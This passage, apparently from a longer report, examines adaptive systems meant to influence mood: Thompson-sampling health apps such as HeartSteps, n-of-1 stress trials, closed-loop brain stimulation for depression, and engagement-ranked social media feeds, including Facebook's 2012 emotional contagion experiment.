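A learning algorithm has to try options with uncertain results, but it also has to use the option that has worked best so far. Thompson sampling balances the two by drawing random numbers. It is the most common method in digital health trials, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025).

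Suppose an app can offer a breathing exercise or a short walk. The reward is 1 if the user then reports feeling better and 0 if not. The app starts with a prior for each option, which is a range of plausible success rates. Here, each prior is the same as if the app had already recorded two successes and two failures. The average is 50 percent, but much higher and lower rates are also plausible.

In each round, the app draws one plausible success rate at random for each option and offers the option with the higher draw. It then records the reward and updates that option's range of plausible success rates. The updated range, called the posterior, serves as the prior for the next round.

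| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record for breathing | 2 successes, 2 failures | 2 successes, 2 failures |
| Record for walking | 2 successes, 2 failures | 2 successes, 3 failures |
| Random draws | Breathing 0.41, walking 0.58 | Breathing 0.55, walking 0.37 |
| Action | Offer a walk | Offer breathing |
| Reward | 0 (no better) | 1 (better) |
| Update | Walking: 2 successes, 3 failures | Breathing: 3 successes, 2 failures |

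After two rounds, the average estimate is 0.60 for breathing and 0.40 for walking. If the ranges follow beta distributions, the standard choice for success rates, the app has a 76 percent chance of offering breathing next and a 24 percent chance of offering a walk. Because it still sometimes offers a walk, it can recover from a misleading start.

Two answers are very weak evidence, though. Even if both exercises work equally well for this user, the app will choose one more often for a while by chance. An observer might mistake this for a personal preference.

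### What HeartSteps learned

HeartSteps, the app that suggests short walks, is the best-documented example. It measures walking, not mood, so it can show how well software learns a person's responses but not how far software can change their feelings.

The first trial, the six-week micro-randomized one described earlier, did not use a learning algorithm. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that it had 44 participants. In a later analysis, Qian and colleagues found that a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14 percent on average, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). Only suggestions to walk had a clear effect; according to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), suggestions to stand up and move briefly did not significantly increase steps.

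The effect also faded. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to it on a logarithmic scale. The line falls from a 66 percent increase on the first day to a 16 percent increase on day 21 and a 21 percent decrease on day 42. A straight line can exaggerate both ends, so it is less certain that the effect became negative than that it shrank. Either way, the response may change within weeks, which makes it harder for an algorithm to learn.

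The next version, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), used a form of Thompson sampling in a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was slightly high. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. The prior came from the first trial. For the first week, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 to collect data on the new user. After that, it updated its estimates every night and used them to choose when to send a suggestion. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 91 of the trial's users in *Did we personalize?*.

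The app estimated the benefit of a suggestion from the user's location, recent use of the app, how much their steps at that time of day had varied over the past week, and how many suggestions they had recently received. Suppose the estimated benefit at some moment is 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, or about 5 percent more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a suggestion with a probability of 0.69, the chance that a random draw from that distribution is above zero. HeartSteps replaced zero with a threshold that accounted for the later downsides of frequent prompting. It also kept the probability between 0.2 and 0.8 so that it would keep collecting data on both sending and not sending. Even someone who did worse with suggestions would therefore have received about one a day.

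Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that an algorithm could in principle learn how each suggestion affects a user's activity and patience days later, but that one person's data are too few and too noisy for this. So HeartSteps estimated the delayed effects once, from everyone in the first trial, and learned only the immediate effect for each new user.

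### Real learning or chance?

Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the app's apparent discoveries about individuals could be accidents of its random draws. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 had forecasts that pointed the same way at least 90 percent of the time. Seventeen of them had forecasts that suggestions would help, and one had forecasts that they wouldn't. They then simulated versions of these users for whom suggestions had no effect, and ran the algorithm on them 500 times. About 20 percent of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so chance could explain the total. But none of the simulated trials had as many as 17 users with consistently positive forecasts.

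The algorithm therefore seems to have learned that suggestions help many people. This lesson is barely specific to individual users, since a fixed rule of always suggesting a walk would have served those 17 users about as well.

The evidence that the algorithm learned when to send suggestions is better. For 39 of 60 users, more than in any simulation, its forecasts consistently depended on how much the user's recent steps at that time of day had varied. Suggestions mostly looked more useful when the steps had been steady. Location also mattered more often than chance would explain, although only 12 users had enough data to check. The designers had expected that how much people had been using the app would matter too, but it did not.

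These findings concern the algorithm's forecasts, not how much people walked. Everyone in the analysis had the learning version, so the data can't show whether it led to more steps than a fixed or random schedule. The year-long trial described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* also has only one group, in which the software keeps randomizing the suggestions.

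In other activity apps, the gain from adapting is uncertain even for walking. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* pools four randomized trials and finds 534 extra steps a day, with an interval from −79 to 1,147. It suggests the gains are smaller when the comparison group gets a non-adaptive program.

### Rewards closer to mood

There is much less evidence from algorithms that learn from mood or stress. The text-message trial described at the start has the right design to test such an algorithm, because it compares messages the algorithm chooses with randomly chosen ones. The replay of the 2018 Intern Health Study data is a weak test, because its random schedule was easy to outperform.

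Other projects reward the software when people are receptive, meaning willing and able to act on a prompt. In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Indian students an app called LogMe for two weeks. Every hour from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., the app prompted them to report what they were doing and whether they were alone, then suggested a task such as neck rolls, listening to music or writing down a worry. Students said whether they would do it at that moment. The algorithm received a reward of 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "yes, but not feasible right now" and 0 for "no".

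Students didn't have to do the task, and the app didn't measure whether their mood changed. They answered 8,162 prompts and missed 2,525. The average reward was above 0.5 in every situation, which the researchers take as evidence that the adaptive system worked. But 0.5 is a low threshold, since a student who always answered "yes, but not feasible right now" would reach it.

A random choice of tasks might have passed it too. Before the study, 19 other students rated which tasks were feasible in which situations, and the researchers removed any task that fewer than 40 percent considered feasible. The remaining tasks for students who were studying had an average rating of 77 percent. Students don't always welcome a feasible task, but the ratings suggest that much of the reward came from the list rather than the learning. Thompson sampling did better than random choice in simulations, but the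 researchers didn't compare the two with real students.

Algorithms seem able to learn when a person is receptive. Sahu and colleagues cite Ally+, a physical activity app in which engagement was 40 percent higher when machine learning timed the prompts than when they were timed at random. If an exercise helps equally whenever people do it, completing 40 percent more exercises would raise the average effect from 0.10 SD to 0.14 SD. The gain would be smaller if people are most willing to do an exercise when they need it least.

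LowSalt4Life 2, a salt-reduction trial that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, shows another risk of rewarding receptivity. When people with high blood pressure arrive at a restaurant or grocery store, the app decides whether to send a notification. The reward is 1 if they open the app within 30 minutes, because the researchers cannot practically measure what people eat right afterwards. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, which the algorithm would count as a failure.

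Unlike HeartSteps, the trial compares the learning algorithm with notifications sent at a fixed probability. After two months, participants with the adaptive app are randomly assigned either to keep receiving notifications with a fixed probability of 80 percent or to switch to the learning algorithm. The results could show how much learning adds to app use and healthier eating, but not how it affects mood.

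### How many decisions learning takes

The slow pace of learning about one person follows from simple statistics. Suppose an app sends a prompt at a random half of N decision points and measures the person's mood after each. Measured in SDs of that person's ratings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)) = 2/√N

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × 2/√N and solving for N gives

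N = (5.6/d)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take 3,136 decisions, or about 627 days at five decisions a day. An effect of 0.3 SD would take 348 decisions, or about 70 days. With one decision a day, as in the Intern Health Study, an effect of 0.1 SD would take more than eight years to detect. LowSalt4Life 2 is expected to make only two to four decisions a week, so even 348 decisions would take roughly 20 to 40 months.

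Learning when a prompt works takes even longer. To detect that a prompt's effect is 0.1 SD larger when a person is in a low mood than at other times, an app needs four times as many decisions, or 12,544, even if the person is in a low mood half the time. At five a day, that is almost seven years. Learning also slows as the algorithm begins to favor one option. If it sends prompts 20 percent of the time, it needs about 56 percent more decisions than if it sends them half the time.

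However, an algorithm can be useful without statistical proof if it chooses the better option more often than not. The table shows the chance that the better of two options has the higher average so far, assuming the app tries them equally often.

| Time at five decisions a day | True difference of 0.1 SD | True difference of 0.3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 62% | 81% |
| 30 days | 73% | 97% |
| 90 days | 86% | 99.9% |

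An algorithm can therefore find large personal differences within weeks. It takes much longer to find small ones, but mistakes about them have little effect. So the size of the real differences between people matters more than the choice of algorithm.

These figures hold only if the person's response stays the same. In the first HeartSteps trial, the estimated effect on day 21 was about a quarter of the effect on the first day. An algorithm that weights all past data equally will be slow to detect such a decline, while one that discards old data has less to learn from.

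### Borrowing data from other users

An algorithm learns much faster when it pools data from many users. If everyone responded in the same way, 91 people with five decisions a day each would provide 3,185 decisions in one week, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. But Gazi and colleagues point out that pooling also shifts the algorithm's choices toward what suits the average user.

A common compromise is partial pooling, which combines the person's own data with the average for everyone:

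estimate for one person = w × own average effect + (1 − w) × average effect across users

The weight w depends on how much people really differ and how much data the person has provided. If the true effects have an SD of s across people, the best weight is

w = s²/(s² + 4/N)

where 4/N is the square of the standard error calculated above. With s = 0.14, the person's own data get a weight of 15 percent after one week (35 decisions), 50 percent after 41 days and 69 percent after 90 days.

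This works well for typical users but takes a long time to recognize unusual ones. Suppose prompts improve mood by 0.15 SD on average but worsen it by 0.12 SD for one particular user. After a week, the combined estimate for this user would typically still be about +0.11 SD, so the app would keep sending prompts. The typical estimate would fall below zero only after about 50 days. An app that used only the user's own data would not start with this bias, but it would often withhold prompts from users they help.

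Data from earlier users can also be out of date or come from a different kind of person. Gazi and colleagues count four deployments of HeartSteps, whose participants included inactive adults, people with high blood pressure and people with obesity. Between deployments, the researchers changed the sensors, the suggestions and the reward. LowSalt4Life 2 also uses partial pooling but updates its model only two and four months after each person joins, partly because running the calculation more often would take too much computing.

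### Do averages hide people who respond strongly?

An app with an average effect of 0.15 SD could still help some people a great deal. An ordinary trial can't identify them, because each participant either gets the app or doesn't. Someone who feels much better after using the app might have recovered anyway.

Researchers can look for indirect evidence by comparing how widely scores vary in the treated and control groups. In antidepressant trials, final depression scores generally vary about as much among people who took the drug as among those who took a placebo. In psychotherapy trials, they vary at most slightly more in the treated groups. Linardon and colleagues found slightly less variation among users of mental health apps than in the control groups.

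As with the apps, this makes it less likely that a minority gets most of the benefit regardless of how ill they would otherwise have been. But equal variation doesn't mean that everyone responds equally. A treated person's score is the score they would have had without treatment plus the effect of the treatment, so

Var(treated) = Var(untreated) + Var(effect) + 2 × Cov(untreated, effect)

The last term is negative if the treatment helps most when people would otherwise have done badly, and it can then cancel out the variation in the effect. A treatment that lifts the unhappiest people toward the average can therefore leave the overall spread of scores unchanged, even though its effect differs greatly from person to person.

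Small differences in effect between people are also very hard to detect. Suppose the average effect is 0.15 SD and individual effects follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.14. The person at the 97.5th percentile then has an effect of about 0.42 SD (0.15 + 1.96 × 0.14), almost three times the average. If individual effects are unrelated to how people would have done otherwise, this variation raises the SD of the treated group's scores by only 1 percent. A trial would need about 83,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

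The table repeats the calculation for larger individual differences, keeping the average effect at 0.15 SD. The third column shows what correlation between the effect and the untreated score would make the two groups' scores vary equally. Higher scores mean better mood.

| SD of individual effects | Increase in SD of scores if effects are unrelated to untreated scores | Correlation that would hide the increase | Effect at the 97.5th percentile |
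|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1% | −0.07 | 0.42 SD |
| 0.30 | 4% | −0.15 | 0.74 SD |
| 0.50 | 12% | −0.25 | 1.13 SD |

A correlation of −0.25 is plausible. In the Intern Health Study, prompts helped after weeks of low mood and did harm after good weeks. Questionnaires can also hide differences, because people with few symptoms have little room to improve their scores. Equal variation is therefore compatible with some people responding several times as strongly as the average, but it isn't evidence that any do.

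Even if people do respond differently to an app, identifying those differences may not raise the average benefit much. With an average effect of 0.15 SD and a spread of 0.14 SD, about 14 percent of people would do worse with the app than without it. Identifying all of them and leaving them alone would raise the average benefit only from 0.15 to 0.16 SD. Learning helps more if the app can choose among several actions. If it has three exercises with the same average and spread, and each person's responses to them are unrelated, giving everyone their personal best would produce an average effect of 0.27 SD.

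### Trials in one person at a time

An n-of-1 trial measures individual differences directly by having each person alternate between treatment and no treatment, or between several treatments, in a planned order. It resembles a micro-randomized trial, but its purpose is to find out what works for each individual.

Vetter, Kurth and Konigorski (2026), in *Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions*, ran 76 such trials with doctors in specialist training in Germany. Each doctor chose either an 8-minute mindful breathing exercise or a 6-minute exercise with the same four-second breathing pattern as the heart patients' stress app. For four weeks, they alternated weeks with and without the exercise and rated their stress daily from 1 to 10.

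On average, mindful breathing lowered stress by only 0.18 points and the other exercise by only 0.07, and both intervals include zero. Estimates for individuals ranged from a 3.0-point fall in stress to a 3.1-point rise. The researchers conclude that the exercises helped 31 people. Ten of them met the researchers' standard for a clear response, at least a 70 percent probability that stress fell by half a point or more.

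The 31 are all the people whose estimated stress was lower in the weeks with the exercise. The other 25 had higher estimated stress in those weeks, so the split is close to the even one expected if the exercise had no effect. Only two of the 56 individual intervals exclude zero, one in each direction, and chance alone would produce about three.

The group of 10 is also weaker evidence than it appears. The doctors submitted 1,123 ratings, or about 20 for each person with an estimate. If a person's stress typically varies by about 1.7 points from day to day, the standard error of an individual estimate is about 0.75 points. With that much noise, six or seven people would meet the standard for a clear response even if the exercises had no effect on anyone. The most extreme estimates are larger than this noise would usually produce, but they could come from people who submitted few ratings. So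 the trials are compatible with large individual differences but provide little evidence for them.

A stronger test is whether people end up better off after learning from an n-of-1 trial what works for them. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 212 stressed American adults. Half followed a 12-week schedule of guided meditation, yoga and brisk walking videos, then received a report showing which of the three had reduced their stress most. The other half used the same videos as they liked and received a report with no recommendation. Everyone then chose one technique to continue for two weeks.

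Average stress, rated three times a day from 0 to 10, fell by 0.50 points from its starting level in the personalized group and by 0.31 points in the other group. The difference of 0.19 points is about 0.11 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.496). Mood ratings improved almost equally in the two groups, by 0.58 and 0.54 points.

One reason may be that the recommendations changed few choices. Of the 81 people in the personalized group who chose a technique, 41 (51 percent) chose the one their report recommended. About 35 percent would have matched by chance, given how popular each technique was. Many people preferred walking, the most common choice in both groups.

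Reported stress fell 0.66 points more among people who followed their recommendation than in the standard group (p = 0.049), while those who ignored it did no better than the standard group. Goodwin and colleagues see this as a sign that personalization can work if people follow the advice, but they warn that they hadn't planned the comparison in advance. People also chose whether to follow the advice, and those who did may have been more motivated or may have already liked the technique that suited them.

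The recommendations may often have been wrong, too. In *Protocol for randomized personalized trial for stress management*, Goodwin, Miller and colleagues (2023) scheduled each technique for two separate two-week blocks. Someone who answered every survey would provide 84 ratings for each technique, but a single stressful fortnight at work would affect half of them and could make a good technique look like the worst of the three.

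The trial was too small to show whether personal selection has a modest benefit. Its interval for the gain runs from about −0.20 to 0.42 SD, which includes both zero and 0.12 SD, the gain calculated above for giving everyone the best of three exercises instead of a random one.

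## Brain stimulation that responds to signs of depression

Phones measure mood poorly and influence it only weakly, so trials of apps can't show how far a loop with better sensing and stronger interventions could shift someone's mood. Deep brain stimulation comes closer to testing this. Surgeons place thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to an implanted pulse generator. Most such devices stimulate continuously at settings a doctor chooses. A closed-loop implant also records brain activity and sends pulses only when it detects a particular pattern.

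### One patient in San Francisco

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Neither several combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her.

The researchers first looked for the best place to stimulate. For ten days, the patient had ten temporary electrodes in brain regions linked to mood, and she rated her symptoms 335 times without knowing which site was being stimulated. Stimulating some sites reduced her anxiety, while stimulating others raised her energy or restored pleasure, according to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021). Stimulation worked most reliably in the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, where it improved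 her symptoms in 11 of 13 tests. In Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression*, she recalls laughing spontaneously for the first time in five years.

They also needed a signal that showed when she was in a bad state. About five times a day, she rested for 15 minutes while the electrodes recorded her brain activity, then rated her symptoms. Fast electrical activity (gamma activity) in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished her worse states from her better ones with 77 percent accuracy.

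Surgeons then implanted a permanent device designed for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala and one in the reward area. For two and a half months, it only recorded brain activity while the researchers tuned the detector. After that, the device sent a six-second burst of weak current to the reward area whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold. She couldn't feel the bursts. Because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep, the researchers limited the device to 300 bursts, or 30 minutes, a day.

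The morning after treatment began, her depression rating on a 100-point scale had fallen from 77 to 23. That drop was about four times the SD of her ratings during the ten days of testing. By comparison, the one-minute exercises in the Graz trials lowered stress by at most 0.15 SD. Her score on the clinician-rated Montgomery–Åsberg scale (0 to 60) fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days and dropped below 10, the cutoff for remission, within several months. About a year later, she says in UCSF's *Treating Severe Depression with On-Demand Brain Stimulation* that the improvement has lasted.

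The sensor also tracked her depression much better than a phone tracked mood. In 16 recordings with the permanent device, gamma activity had a correlation of 0.89 with her depression ratings, compared with roughly 0.29 for the language model agent that inferred mood without a current diary entry. Sixteen recordings from one person are too few to establish the exact correlation, but the gap is large.

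Some of the improvement could still be a placebo response. The clinicians sometimes knew the stimulation settings, and the patient may have noticed the device's effects. In Medical Brief, she says she could probably tell within fifteen minutes that it had fired, because she felt more alert and energetic. Pharmacy Times' *Study personalized brain stimulation alleviates severe depression symptoms* describes a plan to test for placebo effects by alternating six weeks with the device on and six weeks with it off, without telling her which was which. The researchers do not seem to have published the result.

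### Did she need the loop?

The device reached its limit of 300 bursts on 81 percent of days, at about 7:40 p.m. on average. Since the count restarted at 7 a.m., the device must have fired roughly once every two and a half minutes on those days, and a timer could have delivered almost the same dose.

So many detections are also surprising in someone who had largely recovered. The daily number of detections did follow her daily mood better than chance would explain, so the signal contained some information. But on most days the device used it only to choose when to stimulate her, not how much. According to Pharmacy Times, the ten days of testing had also led to a six-week remission, during which the temporary electrodes can't have been responding to her brain activity.

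The gain from adapting can be small even when stimulation is powerful. Suppose stimulation raises mood by 1 SD in a bad state and lowers it by 0.2 SD in a good state, and the two states are equally common:

- constant stimulation: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 SD
- a loop with a perfect sensor: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 SD
- a loop that identifies each state correctly 87 percent of the time: 0.5 × 0.87 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.42 SD

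The 87 percent figure measures how accurately the number of detections predicted this patient's state. At that accuracy, the loop in the example gains only 0.02 SD over constant stimulation, because missing a bad moment loses five times as much as avoiding a harmful burst gains. The loop could still be worth using to save battery power and avoid side effects.

To measure what the loop added for her, the researchers would need to compare it with the same number of bursts delivered to the same site on a timer.

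### Later patients and other closed-loop trials

The San Francisco trial, PRESIDIO, was designed for 12 adults, according to *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, an undated slide deck by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, lists six participants but gives no symptom scores. *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*, on trials.co, lists periods with stimulation on and off and an active control, and shows the trial as still recruiting. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* describes a similar feasibility study for bipolar depression.

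Other psychiatric uses have involved just as few people. For *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025), Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2024 and found five studies, each with one to five patients. The 2021 case was the only one that treated depression. In the others, two of five people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and one of two with binge eating disorder reached remission, and two men with post-traumatic stress disorder improved by a clinically meaningful amount.

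In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in China announced that all six patients with its own closed-loop implant had responded and five had reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and that the team has not published a paper or disclosed which depression scale it used. One patient's symptoms changed markedly when the team switched off her device and eased when they switched it back on, but nothing indicates that she was unaware of the switch.

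The team compares its results with international averages for deep brain stimulation, which are 54 percent for response and 41 percent for remission. With only six patients, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 54 to 100 percent for response and 36 to almost 100 percent for remission. The new system may be better, but these results barely distinguish it from the average.

### Brain signals of depression

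No single signal marks depression in everyone. Stronger gamma activity in the amygdala meant worse symptoms for the San Francisco patient, but Langbein and colleagues cite a man in whom stronger gamma activity in a nearby region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, meant milder depression. In three patients described in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, milder depression was associated with less slow activity and more fast activity in the prefrontal cortex.

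Some signals follow recovery over weeks rather than mood from hour to hour. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, studied patients with continuous stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate, another region involved in mood. They trained software on recordings from five of them to distinguish the first four weeks of treatment, when all five were ill, from the last four, when all were better. They then applied it to a sixth patient, who had recovered and relapsed. The signal indicated the relapse five weeks before the patient's symptom scores did.

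Any algorithm that learns from immediate results risks aiming for the wrong brain state. In these patients, low beta activity, a slower rhythm than gamma, fell in the first weeks of stimulation but rose above its starting level as they recovered. Software that treated the early fall as the goal would have steered them away from the brain state that accompanied recovery.

### Continuous stimulation with and without a sham group

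Uncontrolled studies of continuous stimulation also report large improvements. A "response" usually means that a patient's symptom score falls by at least half.

| Study | Patients | Closed loop | Response with stimulation | Response with sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scangos and colleagues | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 | No sham group |
| Zhejiang University | 6 | Yes | 6 of 6 | No sham group |
| Ventral capsule trial, 2015 | 30 | No | 20% | 14% |
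| Subcallosal cingulate trial, 2017 | 90 | No | 20% | 17% |
| Alagapan and colleagues | 10 | No | 9 of 10 | No sham group |
| Shanghai, first phase | 26 | No | 50% | No sham in this phase |

The highest response rates all come from patients who weren't compared with a sham group. An earlier uncontrolled study of stimulation in the ventral capsule, the region where it worked for the San Francisco patient, had response rates of about 50 percent in 15 patients, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. When other researchers compared stimulation of this region with a sham for 16 weeks, they found no significant difference. The sponsor of the larger cingulate trial stopped it halfway because it seemed unlikely to succeed.

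These failures don't show that stimulation has no effect. With 90 patients, the margin of error for the difference in response is about 17 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Krystal and colleagues also argue that doctors had to choose the dose based on its immediate effects, although they expected improvement only weeks later. Each trial stimulated the same brain region in every patient.

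Better targeting may explain why later results look stronger. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that long-term response to cingulate stimulation rose from about 50 to about 80 percent after researchers began using each patient's own nerve connections to place the electrodes. That improvement came without an automatic loop. The San Francisco and Zhejiang teams both tested sites in each patient and added a loop, so their results can't show how much each step contributed. Choosing the right site once, without any further sensing, could account for most of the benefit.

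A current trial, TRANSCEND, should show whether precisely targeted stimulation works better than a sham. Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026) reports that about 100 adults are receiving implants, only half of which the researchers turn on. If 17 percent of the sham group respond, as in the earlier cingulate trial, a trial of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a response rate of about 42 percent with stimulation. TRANSCEND tests continuous stimulation, so it won't show whether adjusting the stimulation in response to signs of depression adds any benefit.

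Parkinson's disease offers better evidence on that question, because researchers have compared adaptive and continuous stimulation in the same patients. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports a double-blind comparison in which adaptive stimulation left patients with milder movement symptoms (a relative score of 0.33, compared with 0.46) and used 43 percent less energy. Fleeting and colleagues describe a study of walking problems in which the two versions worked equally well at the usual frequency. So even for symptoms that are easier to measure than mood, the gain from adapting ranges from none to moderate.

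### Placebo response, selection and tolerance

Patients may improve after brain surgery but before treatment starts. In the five patients whose recordings Alagapan and colleagues used to train their software, depression scores fell by an average of 4.4 points after surgery, before continuous stimulation began. The total drop by the last weeks of treatment was about 16 points, so roughly a quarter of the improvement came before treatment. Hope and natural recovery could explain this early improvement, although the patients also received some stimulation during the operation.

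It is harder to attribute the whole improvement to placebo. If each patient had a 17 percent chance of responding, as in the sham group of the larger trial, the probability that at least nine of ten would respond would be about one in a million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who know they are receiving stimulation may have higher expectations than people who might be in a sham group. But these patients had already tried many treatments without success, and Scangos and colleagues cite a one-year remission rate of 3.5 percent with usual care.

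Severely ill patients have room to improve a lot, and studying only them can also inflate effect sizes. The ten-patient study required a score of at least 20 on the Hamilton depression scale, so starting scores were tightly clustered, with an SD of 1.64. The average score fell 15 points, from 22.3 to 7.3. Dividing that fall by the SD would give an effect size of 9.1, but in a more varied group with an SD of 6 points, the same fall would be 2.5 SD. Both effect sizes are before-and-after figures, unlike the 0.15 SD for apps.

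The patients also differ from most people who use an app. The Shanghai researchers screened 524 people and included 26, 88 percent of them men, according to *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*. HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation yields improvements in refractory depression* (2025) gives the response rate in the table and a remission rate of 35 percent. PRESIDIO required participants to have variable moods, which make a brain signal easier to find and give a loop more to respond to.

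One of the main arguments for stimulating only when necessary is that the brain may develop tolerance. Continuous stimulation for tremor can become less effective over time, and Scangos and colleagues suggest that intermittent bursts reduce this risk. But in depression there is little sign of general tolerance, even with continuous stimulation. Fleeting and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 172 patients with cingulate implants whose symptoms stayed substantially better over five years. The analysis had no long-term control group, so it can't show how much of the lasting improvement the stimulation caused.

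### What a strong action can do

Stimulation can also move mood too far or in the wrong direction. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* describes how some patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder became unusually elated or even hypomanic. In the earlier uncontrolled study of the ventral capsule, side effects included hypomania and, when a battery ran out, worsening depression. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary evidence that stimulating sites connected to a "depression circuit" relieved depression in people who had it but caused depression in people who didn't. If that holds up, the effect of stimulation varies greatly with a person's state, and adjusting stimulation to that state could help more than the results so far suggest.

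The San Francisco patient's overnight improvement and the immediate effects during testing make it likely that a strong enough action can greatly change one person's mood, even after years of illness. The small effects of apps may therefore reflect weak actions, missed prompts and users with little room to improve, and are not evidence that mood itself is hard to change.

An implant doesn't depend on the user noticing a message or agreeing to an exercise, so its results can't show that software could do the same through a screen. Software would not easily match the implant's effect by repeating weak actions. In the carry-over model used for the stress exercises, where half of each effect remains the next day, a person would have to complete about nine exercises a day, each raising mood by 0.15 SD, to raise average mood by 2 SD. This assumes that the exercises don't lose any of their effect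 through repetition.

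## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

People open social media feeds by choice, often many times a day, so the feeds don't depend on prompts as health apps do. Companies design the feeds to hold attention, and any change in mood is a side effect.

### How the ranking works

For each post it could show, the software predicts how likely this particular user is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including sharing a post, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A ranking system of this kind gives each response a weight and adds up the predictions:

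score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long view) + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top. In the table's invented example, a like has a weight of 1, and a reply and a long view each have a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a long view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's vacation photo | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Insulting political post | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0.03 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.73 |

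A feed ranked for engagement can put an insulting post above one the user is more likely to like. The software then records what the user does, and the company retrains the prediction model on these records. This makes the feed a closed loop, but it measures behavior rather than mood, so a furious reply counts as much as a delighted one.

A feed also learns much faster than a health app. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) found that the median X user saw 94 posts a day. At that rate, a feed could detect a difference of 0.1 SD in about 33 days, compared with 627 days for an app that acts five times a day. But the feed learns which posts hold the user's attention rather than which ones improve their mood.

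### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 people's feeds for a week. The software left out some posts with at least one positive word for one group of users, and some posts with at least one negative word for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

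People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words and 0.04 points more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.07 points fewer negative words and 0.06 points more positive words. No effect size was above 0.02. The article gives the smallest as 0.001, but its other statistics imply about 0.01. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

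Words are a poor measure of mood. The software ignored context, so "not happy" counted as positive. People also write for an audience, so they might match their friends' cheerful tone without feeling cheerful, or hide sadness. The analysis excluded people who wrote nothing that week. Kramer and colleagues also found that users wrote 3.3 percent fewer words when positive posts were missing and 0.3 percent fewer when negative posts were missing. The true effect on mood could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.02 SD.

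In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), people exposed to a news feed expressed signs of depression 51 percent more than similar people who weren't. But the study didn't randomize exposure, and the exposed group's posts were also 59 percent longer, which gave them more room to mention such feelings.

Many people objected that Facebook had run its experiment without asking users. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data use policy when they created their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research,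 but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

### Paying people to leave

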